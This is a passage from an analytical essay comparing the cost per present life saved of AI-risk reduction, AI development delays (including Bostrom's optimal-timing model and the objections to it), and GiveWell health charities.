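The direct test gives a different answer if the risk is higher. At Hubinger's 10% risk within a decade, with the other inputs unchanged, spending a year's GDP would save American lives at $3.4 million each. The answer also depends on who is counted. If American spending protected all 8.3 billion people from Jones's 1% risk, it would cost about $1.4 million per life.

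Jones is also far more pessimistic about how much risk money can remove than the people who estimate costs for donors. On his baseline curve, removing the first 1% of the risk costs about $840 billion. Lifland assumed $3 billion, and even Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure for biological weapons was $250 billion. If we combine Lifland's cost with Jones's 1% risk, saving an American life would cost about $88,000, far below the $10 million limit.

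In a talk in August 2025, Jones called it "straightforward to justify" spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP. At $10 million per life, the spending has to save 10,000 Americans in expectation, which means lowering the risk by about 0.003 percentage points. Under his baseline curve, it lowers the risk by only 0.0012 points, but this curve is a guess, and a program two and a half times as effective would justify the spending. Anyone who trusts the donors' estimates of effectiveness can easily justify the $100 billion, but it is hard to justify if Jones's baseline is about right and only American lives count.

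### A program for the US government

Shulman and Thornley test a list of proposals instead of looking for the best share of GDP to spend. They combine Ord's 10% for AI over the next century with his 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, which gives a 17% risk of a global catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of humanity, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

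As described earlier, Shulman and Thornley expect their proposals to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation. They then convert the lives into money:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| 181,500 lives at $7 million each | $1.27 trillion |
| Discounted at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Share going to Americans alive in 2025 (80%) | $517 billion |

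The proposals therefore pass the cost-benefit test when only present Americans are counted, and would still pass if they lowered the risk by only 0.08 percentage points. Most of the choices in the table are cautious. The $7 million per life is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and 7% is the highest discount rate that US regulators use. The benefits are more than 20 times the cost with the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate.

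The margin is thinner if one values years of life instead of lives. At $100,000 per healthy year and the 7% discount rate, the 0.1-point reduction is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a figure that American researchers often cite, it would be worth half as much, and the program would need a larger reduction to justify its cost.

Without discounting, the program costs at most $2.2 million per American life saved, or $80,000 per life if the count includes all 5 billion people who would die worldwide. This is far less per life than in Jones's baseline, because Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion would remove about an eighteenth of the decade's risk. On Jones's curve, the same sum would remove about a two-hundredth. Neither assumption is based on a measured effect, though Shulman and Thornley consider theirs modest.

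Their result also isn't very informative about AI in particular, because about $300 billion of the cost is for measures against pandemics, such as protective equipment, prototype vaccines and monitoring wastewater for new diseases. They think these measures are worth funding just to prevent another pandemic as bad as Covid. Up to $10 billion is for AI safety research and governance. On the same valuation, the benefit to Americans alive today would cover that spending if it lowered the risk from AI by about 0.002 percentage points over the decade. Ord's estimate of 10% per century is about 1.05% per decade, so the spending would have to remove a little under 0.2% of that risk.

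### What governments have paid to prevent extinction

Estimates of the value of a statistical life come from dangers that kill people one at a time or in small groups. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, checks whether the US government pays similar amounts to protect everyone at once. Her example is asteroid defense. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid to test how to deflect a dangerous one.

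She estimates that $3 billion of spending halved the risk from asteroids. Over ten years, that lowers the chance of losing the US population by 1.2 in 100,000, which saves about 4,000 expected American lives at a cost of $0.75 million each. Jones's equivalent figure is $7.5 million, because he reduces the $10 million to reflect that a 40-year-old would have 30 years left to live when the danger arrives, instead of 40.

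Chevalier counts an asteroid that could destroy a city as killing all Americans if it hits the United States. Counting only asteroids large enough to threaten civilization raises the price to about $1.2 million per life, which is still low. But a low price doesn't prove that people put a low value on survival, because a government that can deflect asteroids cheaply has no reason to pay more. The comparison works only if further spending would save lives just as cheaply and the government still declines it, so she has to assume that returns don't diminish.

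If the low spending does reflect what people want, they may not consider extinction equivalent to 340 million separate deaths. Lashkari also questions that equivalence. But Chevalier thinks the public may struggle to judge small probabilities, since 60% of American adults in a 2023 survey wanted asteroid defense to be NASA's highest priority. If so, the low spending is a mistake rather than a better estimate of what a life is worth.

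Governments also have an incentive to leave the spending to others, because preventing extinction protects everyone, whereas making cars safer mostly protects a country's own citizens. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a minister's lecture that draws on Jones's model, describes human survival as a global public good that each country hopes others will pay for. Chevalier adds that if the United States restricts its own AI developers, other countries may take more risks to catch up. The restrictions would then prevent fewer deaths than the calculation assumes.

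### A threshold 2,000 times as high

A donor who funds any project that saves a life for $10 million or less will fund many that they should reject. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) used Jones's results to argue that the United States should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much on AI safety as the whole world did in 2024. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) A commenter objected that GiveWell's charities save a life for about $5,000. The same money would save 2,000 times as many people there as in a project that only just meets the $10 million threshold.

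Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was addressing a different question. Jones used the government's standard value of a life and counted only Americans so that policymakers could compare AI risk with other dangers they already regulate. Donors can send their money anywhere in the world, but a US agency deciding about safety at home can't choose to buy malaria nets instead, and taxpayers expect it to protect them even when saving a life is expensive.

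The government would be right to fund Shulman and Thornley's program, because it costs $2.2 million per American life saved, less than the $3.69 million to $6.85 million per life for the rear seat belt warnings. But a donor who counts only present lives would be right to give to malaria nets instead, because the program costs $80,000 per life saved worldwide, 15 to 27 times as much as GiveWell's charities.

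The reply doesn't justify every project that costs less than $10 million per life, though, because an agency with a limited budget should still fund the cheapest ways of saving lives first. At the $34 million per American life that Jones's baseline implies, AI safety would rank below the seat belt warnings, even without a comparison to charities abroad.

A donor can also pay to influence government spending. Suppose, as an invented example, that a $1 million campaign raises the chance that Congress funds the $400 billion program by one percentage point. If the program would save 5 million people worldwide in expectation, the campaign saves 50,000 at $20 each. It also commits an expected $4 billion of public money, which would save about 400 Americans if the government otherwise spent it at $10 million per life. Even after subtracting those 400, the campaign would be much cheaper per life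 saved than GiveWell's charities, although the program would be much more expensive than they are.

The post's multiple of 3,000 to 15,000 depends on Jones's guess about effectiveness, because it compares his recommended spending with current spending. Another commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* noticed that the post's summary left out how much risk each dollar removes. The figure for current spending is also out of date. If the field spends $500 million to $1 billion in 2026, as estimated earlier, 1% of US GDP would be roughly 300 to 600 times as much.

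## Delaying a catastrophe compared with preventing it

A pause in AI development, export controls on chips or a tax on data centers could make advanced AI arrive later. If a catastrophe still comes, people alive today will have lived longer before it. The delay also gives researchers and governments more time to make a catastrophe less likely. But if advanced AI would cure diseases, people it could have saved will die during the wait.

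Most published estimates of the cost per life saved assume AI arrives on the same date whether or not anyone spends the money, so they count only the fall in the probability of catastrophe. An estimate for a campaign to slow AI down needs to count all three effects.

### Postponing a certain catastrophe

Suppose a catastrophe is certain to kill everyone, and a program postpones it by a year. The 8.3 billion people alive today gain about 8.3 billion life-years, as many as would be saved by preventing 184 million deaths at 45 years per person. But the catastrophe still kills all of them except the 64 million or so who die of something else during the extra year, and those people gain only about six months each on average. Even if we count them all as saved, they are less than 1% of the population.

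The gap between the two counts remains for longer delays:

| Length of delay | Present people who escape the catastrophe by dying of other causes first | Life-years gained, as a share of what prevention would save |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.8% | 2% |
| 10 years | 8% | 22% |
| 25 years | 24% | 49% |

Which of two programs ranks higher can therefore depend on whether the measure is lives or life-years. If a catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening soon, a program that postpones it by a year saves at most 3.2 million expected lives, but about 410 million life-years. A program that removes 1% of that risk saves more expected lives (4.2 million) but less than half as many life-years (185 million).

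Life-years measure the benefit of a delay better than a count of lives saved. If a catastrophe is delayed by a year, someone who dies of a heart attack the day after it would have happened counts as a life saved, while the extra year that billions of other people live adds nothing to the count.

Holden Clark estimates a cost of $33,000 per life saved, counting a death delayed by ten years as an eighth of a life saved. That fraction fits a newborn with 80 years left to live. For today's population, ten years is about 22% of the life-years at stake, which would lower his estimate to about $19,000.

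### What one day of delay is worth

One back-of-the-envelope estimate values a day's delay of AGI at about $500 million in donations to GiveWell's charities. It reasons that if $300 million saves about 30,000 lives, each life costs $10,000 to save, or roughly $0.50 per day of life. With a 10% chance of extinction and about 10 billion people, delaying AGI by a day gains an expected 1 billion days of life, worth $500 million at that rate.

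The arithmetic is right, but the inputs favor a high estimate. With 8.3 billion people, the value falls to $415 million. GiveWell's range of $3,000 to $5,500 per life comes to 11 to 20 cents per day of life when spread over the 74 years a two-year-old can expect to live. At that price, a one-day delay is worth about $90 million to $170 million. The estimate also depends on the catastrophe otherwise coming soon, while nearly everyone living today is still alive.

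Even the corrected figure is only an upper limit on what a donor should pay, and nobody has a project that reliably buys a day's delay for $100 million. If many such projects existed, they would soon use up the available money, and donors would have to be more selective.

The bigger problem is that the estimate treats the harm of waiting for AGI's benefits as negligible next to the risk of dying, although in the other 90% of cases AGI doesn't kill everyone. About 170,000 people die every day. If AGI would prevent all those deaths in the 90% of cases, a day's delay loses an expected 153,000 lives. The 830 million days of life gained by postponement amount to 2.3 million life-years, so the delay does more harm than good if AGI would have given each of those 153,000 people more than about 15 extra years. If AGI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, that threshold rises to about 150 extra years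 per person saved, and postponement is clearly better.

### How much safer a year must make AI

That comparison leaves out the main reason for waiting, which is to make AI safer. Suppose that launching advanced AI now would kill everyone with probability *p*, and launching it in a year would do so with probability *p′*. There are *N* people, and *d* of them will die during the year of causes that AI would have prevented. If AI can be launched only once, and we ignore deaths that happen either way:

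expected deaths if launched now = *p* × *N*

expected deaths if launched in a year = *d* + *p′* × (*N* − *d*)

Waiting saves lives if the second figure is lower than the first, which simplifies to:

*p* − *p′* > (1 − *p′*) × *d* ÷ *N*

The factor (1 − *p′*) is there because some of those who die waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If AI would prevent all of about 60 million deaths a year, *d* ÷ *N* is 0.72%, so a year's wait has to lower the risk by about 0.7 percentage points. How demanding that is depends on the starting risk:

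| Risk if launched now | Fall needed, in percentage points | Fall needed, as a share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.72 | 72% |
| 5% | 0.69 | 14% |
| 10% | 0.66 | 7% |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.7% |

On these assumptions, a one-year delay can't be justified if the risk is 0.38%, the superforecasters' estimate, because even removing all of the risk would save fewer people than would die during that year. If the risk is 10%, Hubinger's estimate, the delay is justified if the year's work removes at least about a fifteenth of the risk.

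The threshold is lower if AI would prevent fewer deaths. At a 10% risk, a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk by 0.16 percentage points if AI would prevent a quarter of the 60 million annual deaths, and by 0.07 points if it would prevent a tenth. A slow rollout has little effect on the threshold. If cures took 20 years to reach everyone, a one-year delay would push the whole schedule back, and the extra deaths would still add up to about one full year's worth. The threshold is also lower if ordinary medical research would have found the same cures without advanced AI.

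For a campaign that delays AI by a year, the formula gives a net result:

net lives saved = *N* × (*p* − *p′*) − (1 − *p′*) × *d*

If the delay lowers the risk from 10% to 9% and AI would have prevented 60 million deaths, the campaign saves 83 million expected lives and loses 55 million, for a net gain of 28 million. If the risk falls only to 9.5%, the campaign causes a net loss of 13 million. Leaving out the deaths during the wait would make that loss look like a gain of 42 million.

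If we count life-years instead of lives, how much the risk must fall to justify waiting also depends on how long AI would extend lives. Suppose the risk is 10% and AI would give each person it saves another ten years. Deaths during the wait would then lose an expected 540 million life-years, while postponing a catastrophe that still happens would gain about 830 million, so waiting comes out ahead even if the risk doesn't fall at all. But if AI would let people live for 1,400 years, the risk has to fall by about 0.6 percentage points, nearly as much as when we count lives.

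### The case for launching early

The philosopher Bostrom argued against long delays in February 2026, assuming lives of that length. He argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette. He answers the warning that everyone dies if anyone builds it by saying that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" too, only later.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has 40 years left without it and 1,400 with it, so launching raises life expectancy if:

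(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. That cutoff depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year life expectancy. If success extended life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, Bostrom finds that the cutoff would fall to 33%. By the same formula, an extension to 45 years would lower it to 11%.

The comparison with never launching also overstates the case for most real decisions. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, seem to favor building superintelligence eventually. The 97% figure doesn't apply to a choice between launching this year and launching later.

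### How long to wait

Bostrom's timing model is more useful. Everyone faces a constant yearly death rate *m₀* until launch and a much lower rate *m₁* after a successful one. Meanwhile, safety work reduces the risk of extinction by a fixed percentage every year. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to:

(*m₀* − *m₁*) ÷ (*m₀* + *r*)

Here *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, so a 10% fall each year gives *r* = −ln 0.9 = 0.105. If remaining life expectancy is 40 years before launch and 1,400 after it, *m₀* is 2.5% and *m₁* is 0.07%, and the launch should happen once the risk has fallen to 18.6%. The fall from 20% to 18.6% takes eight months.

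Some of the resulting delays, with and without valuing each later year 3% less than the one before:

| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Best delay with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 1% | 31.4 years | 93 years |

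The paper gives 14.3 years in the last row, but the correct figure is 31.4. A commenter found the error by rerunning Bostrom's model, and the formula also gives 31.4.

Waiting is mostly wasted if safety work achieves little, and only a short wait is needed if the work moves very fast. The longest waits make sense when the risk is high and falls slowly. Discounting future years lengthens these waits because it shrinks the value of living for centuries, while dying soon remains almost as bad.

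Two further adjustments partly cancel out. If life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, the best delay in the 20% example drops from 2.6 years to zero. But most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, so an extra decade seems to matter less to someone who already has many left. Once Bostrom allows for this, the best delay rises to 1.1 years.

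His more detailed models separate the time until AGI exists from any pause before its developers deploy it widely. He assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers can study the real system. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for five more. If AGI existed today with a 20% risk, the best pause would last 1.3 years, just long enough to use the two fastest periods. If AGI were five years away, the best plan would be to build it at once, if that were possible, and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

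The advice to hurry depends partly on this burst of progress, for which Bostrom gives plausible reasons but no measurements. He also models safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail, and lets the launch date depend on the results. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. In the same model, selfish actors who want to survive should accept even more risk, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

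Bostrom's formula shows how this could happen. If research lowers today's risk from 25% to 20%, and the risk then keeps falling by 10% a year, a developer who follows the formula launches about two years sooner, at the same 18.6% risk. The research still helps people alive today, because fewer of them die waiting, but it doesn't make the launch safer. Research that speeds up later progress does make the launch safer, because if the risk fell by 20% a year, the developer would wait until it was below 10%.

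### Long lives and early deaths

One LessWrong commenter complained that the 1,400 years seemed arbitrary, and that a million or a billion would favor launching immediately in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary, but replied that his fuller models don't have this problem. In fact, even the simple timing model doesn't. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, it gives:

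| Life expectancy after success | Launch once the risk is down to | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 6.4% | 10.8 years |
| 100 years | 11.5% | 5.2 years |
| 1,400 years | 18.6% | 8 months |
| Unlimited | 19.2% | 5 months |

How long people alive today should wait for AI depends on whether it would greatly slow aging. Extending lives beyond a few centuries hardly changes the answer. If AI would only cure some diseases and add 20 years of life, people alive today should wait more than a decade.

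The death rate before launch matters just as much. A constant rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average of 40 years left to live, but it puts far too many deaths in the near future: about 208 million a year among today's 8.3 billion people, over three times the real number. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so fewer would die during a short wait than the constant rate implies.

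The actual death rate of today's population is about 0.8% a year and will approach 1% in a decade as people age. Replacing the model's 2.5% with this rate, while keeping the 1,400 years, lengthens the best delay in the 20% example from eight months to about nine years. At a 10% risk, the correction changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting about four years. At 5%, launching immediately is still best.

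These results also require the risk to fall by 10% a year, and nobody knows whether it would. If it fell by only 1% a year, a 10% risk would drop by 0.1 percentage points in the first year, well short of the 0.66 needed to make up for the deaths.

### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and mostly ignores what they want beyond their own well-being, though many care about future generations. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and wouldn't agree to even 1%. He offers no survey, but a calculation of life expectancy can't refute a claim about what people would accept.

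Even a modest concern for future generations changes the results a lot. One commenter reran Bostrom's timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. In the example with a 20% risk and 10% progress, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%. Every delay in the original table grew by at least four years. Life expectancy changes little around the best date, so a person can make the launch much safer while giving up little of their own life expectancy.

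In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom said he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible morality, and that it is useful to work out its implications separately. He also thinks "benefit currently existing citizens" is a less bad description of what governments do than equal concern for everyone who might ever live. Another participant answered that valuing future people less is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

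Concern for relatives is less decisive. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and Bostrom expects the two to roughly cancel out. His analysis suggests a deeper conflict between age groups. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying this year, so with a 10% risk of catastrophe, waiting a year is worthwhile for them if it lowers that risk by 0.06 percentage points. Someone with a 10% chance of dying this year would need the risk to fall by about 10 points, which would mean removing all of it. Bostrom notes that giving extra weight to the worst off would favor an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have less time to wait.

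Häggström thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticizes the paper for never mentioning consent. The researcher Jan Kulveit made the related point on LessWrong that the surgery analogy has a planner deciding for the patient. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still want an analysis of the odds. His answer is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle who may act on the result.

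Another commenter focused on a footnote that lets the risk of extinction represent the expected share of people killed. The simple model would then imply that it would be acceptable to kill 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that it leaves out fairness. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance.

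Other critics questioned whether superintelligence and ordinary aging are the only options. Other medical research might extend lives, and people might be able to preserve their brains until medicine could revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would favor waiting longer, but pointed out that longevity research has been slow and that few people sign up for preservation. His paper models a collapse in death rates before launch. With a low discount rate, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 5.1 years for an existing AGI with a 20% risk. But as one commenter noted, he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, so his main results effectively ignore it.

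The model recommends launching when the risk falls to a fixed level, and each year of safety work brings the risk closer to that level. This refutes a further objection, that someone who reran the model every year would always find that they should wait three more years, and so would never launch.

Häggström's sharpest complaint is that people will use the paper's most quotable lines to argue for speed, while its caveats allow Bostrom to deny recommending it. Bostrom does state in the paper that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy, and he lists ways in which a pause could backfire. It could come too early and exhaust the public's patience, drive the work into military programs or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. One commenter replied that several of these describe a failed pause rather than a successful one. But anyone evaluating a campaign for a pause has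 to count its possible failures too. If development moves somewhere less careful, the risk after the delay may be higher than before, and the campaign then adds deaths from the catastrophe to the deaths during the delay.

Bostrom sees fewer of these dangers if the leading developer voluntarily uses its head start to pause. Such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He estimated the current lead at a few months, which is about the length of the optimal pause in his detailed models at a 5% risk.

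## Comparing the result with other ways of saving lives

Instead of funding a safety researcher or a campaign to slow AI down, a donor who counts only present lives could spend the same money on malaria nets. Most people who make this comparison use GiveWell's figures. Its models have typically put the average cost of saving a life through its top charities at $3,000 to $5,500. GiveWell (2021) gives separate estimates for each type of program, last updated in November 2025:

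| Program | Cost per life saved | Cost of what the charity delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | $2 per child |
| Malaria medicine | $4,000 | $7 per child for a season |
| Payments to encourage vaccination | $4,500 | $146 per additional infant vaccinated |
| Malaria nets | $5,500 | $6 per net |

These are averages for 2022 to 2024, rounded up to the next $500. Individual grants vary more. One March 2024 grant for malaria medicine in Nigeria's Borno state was expected to save lives for about $3,500 each, and another in Togo for $6,500. GiveWell (2026) expects all of its giving in 2025, $427 million, to save 86,000 lives, or about $5,000 per life.

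### How a $7 treatment becomes thousands of dollars per life

Saving a life costs far more than treating a child because most treated children would have survived anyway. GiveWell (2024) shows how $3,000 of malaria medicine saves one life in Nigeria:

1. A monthly course costs $1.37, so the money buys 2,189 courses.
2. A child needs 4.4 courses on average to get through the malaria season, so 498 children receive full protection.
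3. Without the medicine, malaria would kill 4.1 children a year among those treated and the older children around them, who also benefit when fewer people carry the disease.
4. About 70% of those deaths, or 2.9, would happen during the season.
5. Academic studies suggest that the medicine prevents 46% of them, or 1.3 deaths.
6. Other funders respond to the donation by moving some of their money elsewhere, which lowers the total to 1.0.

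GiveWell has tested parts of this reasoning for nets. *GiveWell's The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* uses a 2018 review of studies to estimate that a year of effective protection cuts a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%, depending on the location. GiveWell's researchers then compared neighboring households on either side of provincial borders in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where one province had recently received nets and the other hadn't. They found that net campaigns reduced malaria infections and child deaths.

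The number of children who die of malaria is less certain. GiveWell estimates that the disease contributes to 56% of deaths among Congolese children under five, but thinks this could be off by 30% in either direction. According to *GiveWell's Against Malaria Foundation (2026)*, the $276 million grant should prevent 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each. GiveWell's best guess is that the grant does 16 times as much good as its benchmark, which is based on giving cash to very poor people, and the middle half of its estimates runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times. If the number of deaths prevented varies in proportion, the cost per life saved ranges from roughly $3,200 to $12,200.

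Estimates for AI safety often omit the last of the six steps. For instance, Lifland's figure of $375 per life does not account for what other donors would have done. The adjustment used in the Nigerian example would raise it to about $490.

### What the next dollar buys

A donor deciding where to give needs to know the marginal cost, which for health charities too is higher than the average. In 2023, GiveWell estimated that its donations saved a life for $5,000 on average, but that the last grant it made cost about $7,500 per life.

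The gap has probably widened. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, and GiveWell lowered its funding threshold from programs that do 8 times as much good as its benchmark to those that do 6 times as much. *GiveWell's Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment (2026)* explains that GiveWell sets this threshold at the level where it expects to be able to fund every program above it. Extra money therefore tends to pay for programs near the threshold. A program at 6 times the benchmark, with the same mix of benefits as the Congolese nets, would cost about $11,000 per life saved.

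A fair comparison uses marginal costs for both AI safety and GiveWell's health grants. Comparing the average result of past work in one field with the next grant in the other would favor the field judged by its average.

### The break-even price of reducing risk

Benjamin Todd calculated in 2021 how much the world could pay to reduce existential risk before GiveWell's charities became the cheaper way to save present lives:

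break-even price of one percentage point = benchmark cost per life × people counted × 1%

At $3,000 per life and 7.8 billion people, he got $234 billion. The price is higher now because there are more people and because saving a life through GiveWell costs more:

| Benchmark | Cost per life | Break-even price of one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, 2021 | $3,000 | $234 billion |
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | $291 billion |
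| GiveWell's 2025 average | $5,000 | $415 billion |
| Malaria nets | $5,500 | $457 billion |
| A program at GiveWell's current threshold | $11,000 | $913 billion |

These prices assume that the catastrophe would kill everyone soon. If it would kill half of the population, they fall by half.

The $415 billion sounds easy to beat, since the AI safety field probably spends less than $1 billion a year. But if the total risk is only 1%, a full percentage point is all of it. For estimates that start from a relative reduction, it is more useful to ask how high the risk must be for AI safety to match GiveWell's $5,000:

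| Cost of removing 1% of the risk | Source of the cost | Risk needed to match GiveWell |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Wiblin's 1% per doubling, at current spending | 0.5% |
| $3 billion | Lifland | 0.7% |
| $100 billion | Lewis | 24% |
| $250 billion | Millett and Snyder-Beattie, for biological risk | 60% |

With Lifland's cost estimate, AI safety work is expected to save fewer lives per dollar than GiveWell's charities if the chance of extinction is 0.38% (the superforecasters' estimate), but more if it is 3% (the estimate of experts in the same tournament). With the $840 billion cost implied by Jones's baseline, it would save fewer even if extinction were certain.

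### If AI kills or cures the same children

A child saved from malaria this year could die in an AI catastrophe a few years later, which makes the donation less valuable. If the chance of dying this way is *p*, the donation keeps at least 1 − *p* of its value. At Hubinger's 10%, GiveWell's cost of $5,000 per life saved rises to at most $5,600. At 25%, it rises to at most $6,700, while the hypothetical AI program's cost falls to $480. A high risk of catastrophe therefore favors AI safety mainly because it makes safety work more valuable, since it reduces the value of malaria nets only slightly.

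The freshman's calculator from April 2026 makes a larger adjustment, using three scenarios:

| Scenario | Probability | Share of a donation's value that remains |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives and goes well | 28.5% | 10% |
| AI catastrophe | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| No AGI yet | 71.3% | 100% |

In the catastrophe scenario, a child saved at age two dies at about four, after living only a small part of the 58 years they would otherwise have had. In the good scenario, AI soon ends malaria and poverty, so the author reasons that the child would have been saved anyway. Averaged over the three scenarios, a donation keeps 74% of its value, which raises the cost per life from $4,000 to about $5,400.

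The discount in the good scenario is mostly a mistake. The calculator covers donations made before AGI arrives, and a cure in 2033 can't help a child who died of malaria in 2030. Donations that save children before the cure should keep their full value in that scenario. The cost would then be about $4,010 per life, or $4,300 if Samotsvety's 25% replaces the mistaken 0.75%.

The calculator also discounts only the donations. Its author argues that the value of preventing a catastrophe doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, and a good outcome from AI indeed can't rescue the victims of a bad one. But the calculator measures the child's life in years, while counting everyone saved from a catastrophe as a full life, even if they are 80. People alive today have about 45 years left on average, compared with the child's 58. Counting years for both would reduce the present-life benefit of safety work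 to 78% of the calculator's figure, almost canceling the discount on donations.

Someone who expects the danger to return every year also needs to discount both sides of the comparison, because people who survive one AI catastrophe could die in the next.

Discounting for a good AI outcome makes more sense when a donation takes years to save anyone. The nets in the Congolese grant will reach households between 2027 and 2029, and Lewars (2026) says in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* that the grant changes when the charity will use new donations. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) says one reason to spend sooner is that AI might make the world much richer and so reduce the need for health donations.

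That might not happen quickly. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* argues that AI's effect on poorer countries depends on what is holding them back. Malaria medicine already costs only $7 per child per season, so a better drug would help less than more money and staff to deliver the existing one.

The prospect of AI has a larger effect on the estimated value of health programs whose benefits arrive over decades. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (TAI is transformative AI) argues that GiveWell should discount future benefits by more than 4% a year because AI or some other upheaval could make its forecasts irrelevant. A rate of 7% would cut the estimated value of deworming by 45% to 46%, since GiveWell funds deworming largely because treated children may earn more as adults. The higher rate would hardly change the estimate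 of how many lives nets save next year.

### Counting years instead of lives

GiveWell's charities mostly save young children, so counting life-years usually favors them over AI safety. But malaria nets also protect older people. *GiveWell's Against Malaria Foundation* estimates that a December 2024 grant will prevent the deaths of about 17,000 children under five and 10,000 older children and adults.

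Suppose the young children would otherwise live another 65 years and the others another 40. The average is then 56 years, only about a quarter more than the 45 years lost by the average victim of an AI catastrophe today. This gives:

| Use of the money | Cost per life | Years per life | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland's AI estimate | $375 | 45 | $8 |
| Hypothetical AI program | $2,400 | 45 | $54 |
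| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 65 | $54 |
| Nets in the Congolese grant | $4,100 | 56 | $74 |
| Malaria nets, 2022–2024 average | $5,500 | 56 | $98 |

The hypothetical program clearly costs less than vitamin A supplementation per life saved, but about the same per year of life saved. In Lifland's estimate, the advantage over GiveWell's charities is so much larger that the ages of the people saved make little difference to the comparison.

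Coefficient Giving's threshold for health grants is $100 per year of healthy life. At 56 years per life, that is about $5,600 per life saved, roughly half the $11,000 estimated above for a program at GiveWell's threshold. The two funders measure benefits differently, so their thresholds are hard to compare.

People alive today have about 370 billion life-years left, so at $100 per life-year, the break-even price of reducing AI risk would be $370 billion per percentage point. This is close to the $415 billion from counting lives, so the choice between counting lives and counting life-years matters much less than the cost of reducing the risk.

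### Preparing for other catastrophes

Some work on other catastrophes may save present lives even more cheaply than AI safety:

| Work | Published cost per present life |
|---|---|
| Food for a 10% fall in world production | $0.20–400 |
| Food for a nuclear winter, counting one country | $1–20,000 |
| AI safety, Denkenberger and colleagues | $16–12,000 |
| AI safety, Lifland | $375 |
| Preventing biological catastrophes, Lifland | $1,000 |
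| Preventing nuclear war, Lifland | $1,250 |

The food estimates, which Denkenberger and colleagues cite from earlier work, are for feeding people after disasters that destroy crops or block sunlight, as smoke would in a nuclear winter. Denkenberger and colleagues put the cost of government planning for food without sunlight at only $1 million to $30 million. These preparations are especially valuable if only present lives count, because they could keep huge numbers of people from starving even in disasters that would not cause extinction.

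These estimates call for caution, partly because Denkenberger works for an organization that develops these plans. One of the modelers also noted that the comparison with GiveWell covered only the first few hundred million dollars of such work, so the work may become less cost-effective if a large donor funds it.

Lifland's figure for nuclear war assumes a 40% chance of war this century, 5 billion deaths and a cost of $25 billion to remove 1% of the risk:

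$25 billion ÷ (5 billion deaths × 40% × 1%) = $1,250 per life

The $25 billion is a tenth of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure for biological risk. Using their full $250 billion would raise the cost per life from $1,250 to $12,500. The $1,250 also rises, to about $2,800, if the risk is spread evenly over the century, because some people would die of other causes first.

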